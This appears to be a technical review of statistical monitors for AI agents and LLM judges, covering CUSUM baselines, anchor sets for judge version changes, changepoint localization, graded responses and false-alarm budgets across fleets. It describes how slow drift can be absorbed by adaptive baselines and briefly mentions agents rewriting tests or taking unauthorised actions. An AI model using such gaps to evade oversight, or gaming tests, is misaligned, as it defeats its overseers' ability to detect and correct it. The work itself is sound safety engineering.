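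The main drawback of a moving baseline is that it can absorb a slow change, harmful or harmless. Helm and colleagues prove that once the window contains only scores from after a lasting shift, the probability of an alarm is no higher than it was before the shift. Replacing the Shewhart chart with CUSUM does not solve this, because the scores still look normal relative to the new baseline. CUSUM with a fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it accumulates legitimate learning as evidence of a departure.

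*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) shows absorption in a scripted simulation of an agent that gradually switches from safe tools to riskier ones. One detector compared the last 30 steps with the agent's own history, which soon included the new behaviour. Its score peaked at 0.388 and then fell to 0.270, although the agent had not returned to its old behaviour. The evidence is mixed, because this score still ended higher than that of a detector with a frozen baseline in two of three scenarios. The two scores measure different things, so their levels are not directly comparable. Each scenario also had only one 300-step simulation.

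Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift. They have proved this only for their own fixed and moving charts. The conjecture is convincing for a monitor that has only the scores, because no rule can separate changes that produce the same scores, as shown earlier. But an operator often has other information. In the simulation, the answers to 40 questions should never change once the agents have learned them, so a monitor could keep a fixed baseline for those. For the other 10, it could check whether each answer is currently right, which separates learning from error without using past behaviour. Many real tasks have no such answer key, and the conjecture may well hold in practice for those tasks.

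### How much a changed judge moves the scores

Language model providers often replace one version with another, and an operator may also edit the judge's instructions. When a score moves after such a change, the score alone is not enough to determine why. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

Changing a judge's version can shift its marks substantially. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), successive versions of several judges marked the same 977 school essays. All five version changes shifted the average mark, by between 19 and 133 points out of 1,000. Three made the judge stricter and two made it more lenient. The largest change would have made a group of students appear to decline by 133 points even if their writing had stayed the same.

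It is also hard to predict whether a newer judge will be stricter or more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter, using proposals for machine-learning research. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a set of 48 proposals, but the newer of two Qwen models was more lenient than the older by about 0.3 standard deviations.

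A shift of this size has the same effect as a badly estimated baseline. If a new judge raised every straying score in the running example by 0.45 standard deviations, the ARL of the CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ would fall from 938 steps to about 47.

### Li's anchor set

To separate the two explanations, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds a second stream of scores that the monitored system cannot affect. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items, called the *anchor set*. The current judge then re-scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every fifth new item. The anchors and their labels stay the same, so only a change in the judge can shift these scores systematically.

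With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, let $y$ be the judge's score for an anchor and $h$ the human label. The method rescales the gap between them to

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2},$$

and compares it with $q_0$, the average value of $g$ over the whole anchor set when monitoring began. The judge need not agree with people at the start, because $q_0$ absorbs any constant difference.

A second e-process tests for changes in this gap, using two bets for each rubric (a quality that the judge scores, such as correctness). The bet that the judge has become stricter multiplies the bettor's money by $1 + \lambda(q_0 - g)$, and the bet that it has become more lenient multiplies it by $1 + \lambda(g - q_0)$. With $R$ rubrics, the anchors raise an alarm when the money from any bet reaches $2R/\alpha$, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to $\alpha$. For five rubrics and $\alpha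 = 10\%$, that threshold is 100.

Meanwhile, the main e-process looks for a fall in the quality of new items. Li combines the two alarms into one of three verdicts, using a *guard window* of $W$ items:

- **None**, if neither process raises an alarm.
- **Judge**, if the anchors raise an alarm before the main process does, or no more than $W$ items after it.
- **System**, if the main process raises an alarm and the anchors do not do so within the next $W$ items.

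Suppose the main process raises an alarm at item 700 and $W$ is 300. The verdict is "judge" if the anchors also raise an alarm by item 1,000, and "system" otherwise. The window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new items, so the main process may raise an alarm before the anchors do.

The guarantee covers only one kind of error, a "judge" verdict when the system has changed and the judge hasn't. The probability of this error is at most $\alpha$, however wide the window is. The probability of the opposite error, attributing a change in the judge to the system, depends on which process is faster. If both have changed, the verdict is "judge" by design, because the main alarm can't be trusted until someone recalibrates the judge. A real change in the system could therefore go unconfirmed for a while.

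### Results on two real judge changes

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a dataset of assistant replies scored on five rubrics, and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries scored on four. Each test used 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with the change at item 300. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item.

In the first real change, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. It was slightly more lenient on nearly every rubric, by at most 0.072 on a 0-to-1 scale. The anchors detected this in all 60 HelpSteer2 streams, after a median of 498 items, and in 50 of the 60 TL;DR streams, after a median of 555. With only 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 items, detection fell to 4 of 60 streams on each dataset.

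The method never attributed the lenient judge's effect to the system, but this is weak evidence about the verdict rule. The main process looks only for falling scores, so a judge that raises them could hardly trigger it.

The second change is a better test. Li kept the same model but told it to mark more strictly, which lowered most scores. Half of the streams also contained a real decline in the system, but the method is designed to return "judge" for those too. With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly returned "system" in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams. Widening the window to 300 reduced this to 10. On TL;DR, where the new instructions lowered scores more, the number fell from 5 to 0. With the wider window, the method attributed no fewer real declines to the system, but it took longer to do so.

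Li also ran two other detectors on the same anchor scores. The first was a rolling z-test of the latest gaps, run at the 5% level after every score. The second was Page–Hinkley, with a threshold calibrated on separate unchanged streams to give false alarms in 10% of them. Each cell of the next table gives the figure for HelpSteer2 first, then the one for TL;DR.

| | Anchor e-process | Rolling z-test | Page–Hinkley |
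|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in unchanged streams | 3%, 3% | 75%, 67% | 8%, 3% |
| New model detected | 97%, 83% | 73%, 83% | 8%, 40% |
| Stricter instructions detected | 97%, 100% | 73%, 83% | 65%, 100% |
| Median delay for the new model, in items | 498, 555 | 130, 168 | 555, 550 |
| Median delay for the stricter instructions, in items | 370, 205 | 138, 72 | 530, 248 |

The detection rates appear to count only alarms that came after the change, which would explain why 60 of 60 becomes 97% here and why the z-test's rate is 73%. The z-test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and detected the change in the other 44. It is fast and sensitive, but an operator could not act on its alarms. A z-test with a higher, calibrated threshold would be a fairer comparison, but Li did not test one.

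On HelpSteer2, Page–Hinkley detected the new model no more often than it gave false alarms. The change came after only 60 anchor scores, so the detector's running average may have absorbed part of the shift. The e-process had the advantage of a baseline measured on all 200 anchors.

Two features of the tests probably make the e-process look better than it would in practice. First, Li stored each judge's scores and reused them, so an unchanged judge always gave the same anchor the same score. A live judge's scores vary from call to call, which adds some error to $q_0$ and makes the guarantee approximate. Second, every change came early. The size of each bet depends on the average of all past gaps, so after months of healthy scores the bets would be slow to respond to a change. Restarting them at every step, as an e-detector does, would fix this, but would guarantee a minimum ARL instead of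 a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

### Comparing the judge with its own earlier scores

A change in a judge can be detected without human labels. Sunkavalli compared two versions' marks for the same essays, so differences between the essays largely cancelled out. With 20 essays, this comparison caught four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, took about 100 essays. Li's process compares the judge with people, so it is also affected by anchors on which the judge and the human label always disagreed. Betting on the difference between the judge's new and original scores for each anchor might therefore detect a change faster.

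Sunkavalli's test is for a single comparison, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. An operator who repeated it every week would expect two or three false alarms a year. The operator still needs human labels to decide which version of the judge is closer to the intended standard, and to correct the new scores. In Sunkavalli's data, calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays reduced the false decline of 133 points to almost nothing on average, with a typical error of about 7 points.

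### Changes that the average gap does not show

A judge can change in ways that barely affect its average score. When Zhang and Yang replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4, the average over 220 proposals moved by only 0.11 standard deviations, but the new version was 0.80 stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. A monitor that tracks the average gap would miss most of this change. One remedy is to bet separately on the anchors that people rated good and those they rated bad. That doubles the number of bets, so the threshold in Li's example would rise from 100 to 200, and each group would receive only half of the anchor scores.

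Mistral Small 3.2 failed differently, by giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and no detector could find a departure in scores that hardly vary. It still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, so reading a few of its replies would not have exposed the problem.

Zhang and Yang therefore propose testing a new judge before using it, with about 200 calls on a small set of anchors. The test first checks whether the scores still separate good work from flawed work. If they don't, the operator should not use the new judge. It then checks whether the two versions rank the anchors differently, beyond the variation seen when one version scores them twice. If they do, the operator should re-score the old items or keep the old judge. Recalibrating the scale is enough only if the ranking is intact. The thresholds are provisional because Zhang and Yang chose them after seeing much of their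 data.

### What to keep fixed and what to let adapt

Neither Helm and colleagues nor Li tested a monitor that handles both learning agents and changing judges, but their results suggest how to build one. The operator should keep the anchors and their human labels fixed. The baseline should also stay fixed for behaviour that never becomes acceptable, such as taking actions the user has not authorised, because a rise in those scores is never legitimate adaptation. The operator should also keep full records of healthy episodes, not just their scores, because the old scores can't be compared directly with those from a new judge.

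Keeping the judge fixed also makes sense, but it is not always possible. One of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable partway through the study when its provider restricted access. After a forced change, the operator can have the new judge re-score the stored healthy episodes and set a new baseline from the results. The operator also needs to have it re-score the recent episodes and then recalculate any running CUSUM total, which would otherwise add up scores on two different scales. This keeps the evidence of a departure that may already be under way.

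The baseline for ordinary work can adapt, preferably with a gap between the scores used to set it and the current ones, as in C2. A second chart should compare the same current scores with a fixed baseline. If the fixed-baseline chart repeatedly raises alarms and the adaptive one does not, the agents have gradually moved away from their original behaviour, and someone should read a sample of recent episodes. If the new behaviour is acceptable, that person can approve it as the next fixed baseline. This review takes some human time whenever agents learn something substantial, but it ensures that the fixed baseline changes only with someone's approval.

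Li points out that if people's idea of good work changes, the anchors must be relabelled because the old labels no longer represent it. For agents, each anchor would be the record of a whole episode, and the set should include excursions and departures as well as healthy behaviour. These records take longer to label and cost more to re-score than the short replies in Li's tests. If the judge scores every episode, re-scoring one anchor for every five new episodes adds a fifth to the scoring cost.

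## What to do after an alarm, and how to monitor many agents at once

After an alarm, an operator has to work out when the change began and how to respond. If an agent has been rewriting tests for the last ten steps, its earlier work may be sound, so the operator needs to know which files to check and which to keep.

### Estimating when the change began

CUSUM estimates that the change began at the step after its total was last zero. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) gives an equivalent rule, which is to sum all the log-likelihood ratios since monitoring began, letting the sum fall below zero, and place the change just after the sum's lowest point. The scores after that point contain the most evidence of a change.

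This estimate is too early if chance has already raised the total above zero when the change happens, because the last zero then comes before the change. It is too late if the total falls back to zero after the change. Wu (2004), in *Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure*, calculated and simulated both errors for alarms that come after a real change. With $k = 0.5$, $h = 10$ and a shift of 1, they nearly cancelled, but the estimate was still off by about three steps on average. For a shift of 1.5, it was about 1.6 steps too early on average, because a larger shift makes a late return to zero less likely. A smaller allowance made the bias worse. With $k = 0.25$ and a shift of 1.25, the estimate was about six steps too early.

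Excursions can cause larger errors. Suppose the running example's excursion raises $S$ to 4, four average healthy steps lower it to 2, and a departure then begins. $S$ reaches 5 after six more steps. It was last at zero before the excursion, so the estimated start of the departure is eight steps too early, and the operator might discard good work.

A Bayesian detector's run-length distribution gives a probability for each step at which the change could have started. In the running example, suppose the size of the shift is known, all starting steps are equally likely beforehand and the scores follow their average path. The true starting step then has a probability of 24%, and the nine steps centred on it have a combined probability of 90%. If the model and the prior are right, these probabilities need no correction even though the data determined when the detector stopped.

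### Confidence sets that allow for the alarm

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct a set of likely starting steps without a prior. They prove that if the detector has a finite ARL, no set of past steps can contain the change point with 90% probability in every case, because a late enough change will almost always come after a false alarm. They therefore guarantee coverage only for alarms at or after the change:

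$$P(\nu \in C \mid T \ge \nu) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\nu$ is the change point, $T$ is the alarm time and $C$ is the set. The method considers each step $j$ up to the alarm:

1. It measures the evidence that the scores just before $j$ had already changed, and the evidence that the scores from $j$ onwards were still healthy. Either would count against $j$ as the starting step. $M_j$ is the larger of the two.
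2. It simulates healthy streams to estimate $r_j$, the probability that the detector would reach step $j$ without a false alarm.
3. It keeps $j$ in the set if $M_j < 2/(\alpha r_j)$.

The factor $r_j$ is needed because the guarantee covers only streams where the detector was still running when the change came. If the change comes late compared with the ARL, $r_j$ is small and the set widens.

Saha and Ramdas tested the method on a shift in the mean from 0 to 1, using a CUSUM with a threshold of about 6.9. The 90% confidence sets for the start of the change contained about 12 steps on average, nearly as many as the mean detection delay of about 13. A version with simulated thresholds reduced the sets to between nine and ten steps. When they specified only that the mean was at most 0.25 before the change and at least 0.75 after it, the sets grew to about 24 steps. In a separate comparison,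 an interval that Wu later developed specifically for CUSUM contained the true start in only 77% to 84% of cases, short of its 90% target.

The condition $T \ge \nu$ matters in practice. In the same comparison, with a change at step 500, the new sets contained the true start in 90% of cases where the alarm came after the change, but in only 51% to 55% of all cases. The operator therefore has to check that a change has occurred before relying on the set.

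The general method requires knowing the baseline, or the worst case among the possible baselines. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) removes this requirement and works with any detector. For a finished record, *Changepoint localization via nested exchangeability tests* (2026) compares the real sequence with reordered versions of it, using only those in which the detector still finds a change. This method would suit an operator who replays a completed episode.

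An operator who wants to restore an agent's earlier state should return to a point before the earliest step in the set. Returning to the single most likely step could leave faulty work in place for the agent to build on. Choosing the earlier point discards a few good steps, which is usually a small loss. In Dubey's repair experiment, explaining which check had failed helped more than repetition alone.

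### Graded responses

Two thresholds ease the trade-off between acting quickly and sparing agents that would recover. At the lower threshold, the operator takes a step that requires little effort and is easy to reverse, such as reviewing the agent more closely or removing its permission to delete files. At the higher threshold, the operator suspends the agent or rolls back its work. The proof that waiting is unavoidable still applies, so many temporary changes will cross the lower threshold, but each mistaken response does much less harm.

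Consider an example with these assumptions:

- In every 10,000 steps, agents make 20 of the running example's excursions and five departures.
- Suspending an agent needlessly costs 20 units, and restricting its permissions costs 1.
- An agent that has departed does 10 units of harm per step, or 2 while restricted. Excursions do no harm.
- Restrictions do not affect the scores, and they end when the CUSUM total returns to zero.

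At $h = 5$, chance causes about 11 false alarms per 10,000 steps, and about eight of the 20 excursions also cause an alarm. At $h = 10$, both kinds of alarm almost disappear, but the mean delay rises from 10.3 to 20.3 steps. The next table gives the expected costs per 10,000 steps.

| Policy | Needless suspensions | Restrictions | Harm from departures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend at $h = 5$ | 373 | 0 | 515 | 888 |
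| Suspend at $h = 10$ | 4 | 0 | 1,015 | 1,019 |
| Restrict at 5, suspend at 10 | 4 | 24 | 615 | 643 |

The graded policy's total loss remains the lowest of the three as long as a restriction adds less than about 11 units and prevents harm. If a restricted agent still did 10 units of harm per step, the graded policy's total would be 1,043, the highest of the three.

An alert to a human reviewer prevents harm only if the reviewer can act on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each message include the outcome at stake, a question the reviewer can answer in one line, the options and a preferred option. The reviewer must also have the power to reject the work, narrow its scope or let it resume. Irreversible actions need a check beforehand, because a later one can only record what happened.

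### A test of retraining, alerts and rollback

In November 2026, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, published a test of graded responses to concept drift. They used ordinary classifiers, not language-model agents, on eight real data streams and five real streams with artificial changes. Their framework chooses among three responses:

- **Retrain** if a detector has found drift, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has fallen by a set amount.
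- **Alert** if there are signs of trouble but the conditions for retraining are not all met.
- **Roll back** to the old model if the retrained one fails a trial, in which it handles a fifth of the inputs and then all of them. It fails if it is clearly less accurate than the old model or no better than always predicting the most common class. Corrupted inputs also trigger a rollback.

After a rollback, the framework temporarily blocks retraining. If the cause was corrupted data, the block lasts until the data are clean or a time limit expires. If the new model was simply poor, the framework can lift the block early when accuracy collapses.

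Sadeghian and colleagues scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its responses. The penalty for an alert was 5% of the penalty for retraining, and the penalty for a rollback was 20% of it. They compared the framework with six other policies. They repeated the tests 30 times, with different random assignments of inputs during the trials.

They had expected the framework never to do meaningfully worse than the simpler policies, but the results did not support this. When retraining cost as much as one wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was either to retrain on a fixed schedule or to retrain whenever the detector found drift. On four streams, the framework beat both of these policies and doing nothing, but only when the cost of retraining fell within a certain range. On one of them, that range was 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions. Frequent retraining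 was better below the range, and doing nothing was better above it. A policy that weighed the expected benefit of retraining against its cost beat the framework on ten of the 13 streams when retraining cost ten wrong predictions or fewer.

The framework avoided many premature responses. On a stream with one artificial abrupt change, it retrained twice before the change, compared with 17 times for the policy that retrained after every detection. Some of this early retraining may have been justified, because the underlying data also contained real drift.

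Rollback was less successful. In 22 of 30 repetitions on a stream with subtly corrupted data, the framework rolled back after the corruption began, yet it still scored well below the policies that kept retraining. When retraining used few resources, removing the trial, and therefore rollback, improved the framework's score on 11 of 13 streams. The trials often rejected models that would have done better than the old one.

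These results are only indirect evidence about agents. No one acted on the alerts in the simulation, so an alert alone could not reduce errors, much like a restriction that prevents no harm in the cost example. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the value of human review. But they suggest that an operator should compare any graded policy with simpler ones at realistic costs, because extra checks can delay a helpful response.

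### False alarms across many agents

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one agent can be unmanageable for thousands. At $h = 5$, each healthy agent in the running example has an ARL of 938 steps, so 10,000 such agents produce about 11 false alarms on average each time they all take a step. To reduce this to one false alarm for every 1,000 steps they all take, each agent needs an ARL of about 10 million steps. By Siegmund's formula, that requires a threshold of about 14.3, which gives a mean delay of about 29 steps.

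The delay is less than three times as long, although false alarms are more than 10,000 times rarer. But a delay of 29 steps is longer than many episodes, so agents with short tasks would finish before the alarm. If each agent makes one excursion every 500 steps, as in the cost example, excursions would also add about three alarms per 1,000 steps to the total, even at the higher threshold.

Operators may care more about what share of the reported agents have really changed. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of reports that are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that a method with a finite ARL cannot guarantee a false discovery rate below 100%. If no agent ever changes and the operator waits for the first report, that report must be false. Raising the ARL delays the report but leaves the false discovery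 rate at 100%.

They therefore limit the false discovery rate in proportion to the expected monitoring time. Their method keeps one e-detector for each of $K$ agents and sorts the values from largest to smallest. It then finds the largest number $r$ for which

$$M^{[r]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha r},$$

where $M^{[r]}$ is the $r$-th largest value, and reports the top $r$ agents. With 100 agents and $\alpha = 1/8{,}000$, a single agent needs a value of 800,000, but ten agents need only 80,000 each. One false report among ten does less damage to the false discovery rate than a false report on its own.

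The false discovery rate is at most $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[T]$, where $T$ is now the time at which the operator stops. If the method reports $N$ agents, each has a value of at least $K/(\alpha N)$. Each false report adds $1/N$ to the share of false reports, and $1/N$ is at most $\alpha/K$ times that agent's value. A healthy agent's value averages at most $\mathbb{E}[T]$, so adding up over all $K$ agents gives the bound. With $\alpha = 1/8{,}000$ and monitoring for at most 400 steps, the bound is 5%.

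Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams, some of which shifted by 0.5 standard deviations. The delays below are the average number of steps each method took to report 80% of the changed streams.

| Method | Chance of any false alarm in 400 healthy steps | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, threshold 8,000 | 97% | 61 | 68 |
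| Separate charts, threshold 800,000 | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Threshold $800{,}000/r$ | 3% | 85 | 77 |

The adjustable threshold recovers some of the lost speed, especially when many streams change.

### When agents change together

Agents that share a model, a judge or a package server do not vary independently. If each agent's ARL is correct, this dependence does not change the average number of false alarms, but it can make them arrive in bursts, so an operator might see none for days and then hundreds at once.

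Dandapanthula and Ramdas's guarantee allows dependence between streams, provided that each bet is fair given the past scores of *all* the agents. Scores that vary together at the same step can satisfy this condition. But if an outage reaches some agents a step before others, the early scores predict the later ones, and bets based on each agent's own history are no longer fair. To keep the bets fair, the monitor would have to include the server's status or the other agents' scores in its predictions.

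Pooling scores across agents can greatly speed up detection of a change they share. Suppose a model update raises the mean score of each of 10,000 agents by 0.1 standard deviations. For a single agent, Siegmund's formula gives a mean delay of about 1,960 steps at an ARL of 10 million, even if the CUSUM is designed for a shift of that size. If the scores are independent across agents, the standard deviation of their average is 0.01 times that of a single score, so the update shifts the average by ten of its own standard deviations and is obvious immediately.

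Even a weak shared influence removes most of this advantage. If every pair of agents has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average rises to about 0.1. The update then shifts the average by only one standard deviation, and a CUSUM with an ARL of 938 would need about ten steps to detect the shift. An operator should therefore estimate the variation of the average from past data, not calculate it by assuming independence.

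In their simulations, Dandapanthula and Ramdas also found that detectors that pool evidence across streams usually raised an alarm sooner than methods that had to identify which streams had changed. It makes sense to run both kinds. If the pooled detector raises an alarm, the operator can check for a recent update to the model, tools or judge before suspending individual agents, because reversing one faulty update may fix them all.

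### How many alarms people can review

Published figures suggest that companies already have far more alarms than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two per thousand, and that people review about 50 of them. OpenAI's reporting implies that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' records for review. People often see a case only after an AI system has reviewed it, so the quality of that first review matters a great deal.

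Small samples also make it hard to measure a monitor's errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking flagged cases to estimate false alarms and sampling unflagged ones to estimate misses. But if people read 50 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find no problems, the true rate of problems among unflagged transcripts could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

Sorting alarms by severity can reduce the number that people have to review. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), fixed rules sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 less severe ones to automated monitoring, a 43-fold reduction. This reduction follows from how the rules define severity, so it doesn't show that the other findings were harmless.

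*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If alarms exceed it, the operator should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The same limit can help set the threshold. Suppose 10,000 agents take 100 steps a day each and reviewers can handle 200 alarms a day. A threshold of about 6.7 would keep chance false alarms within that limit. But with one excursion per 500 steps, excursions would add roughly 235 alarms a day. Raising the threshold to about 7.5 brings the total back to around 200, with a mean delay of about 15 steps.

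*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends inserting known failures into the review queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The test should run under the normal workload, because people may miss problems in a busy queue that they would notice with more time.
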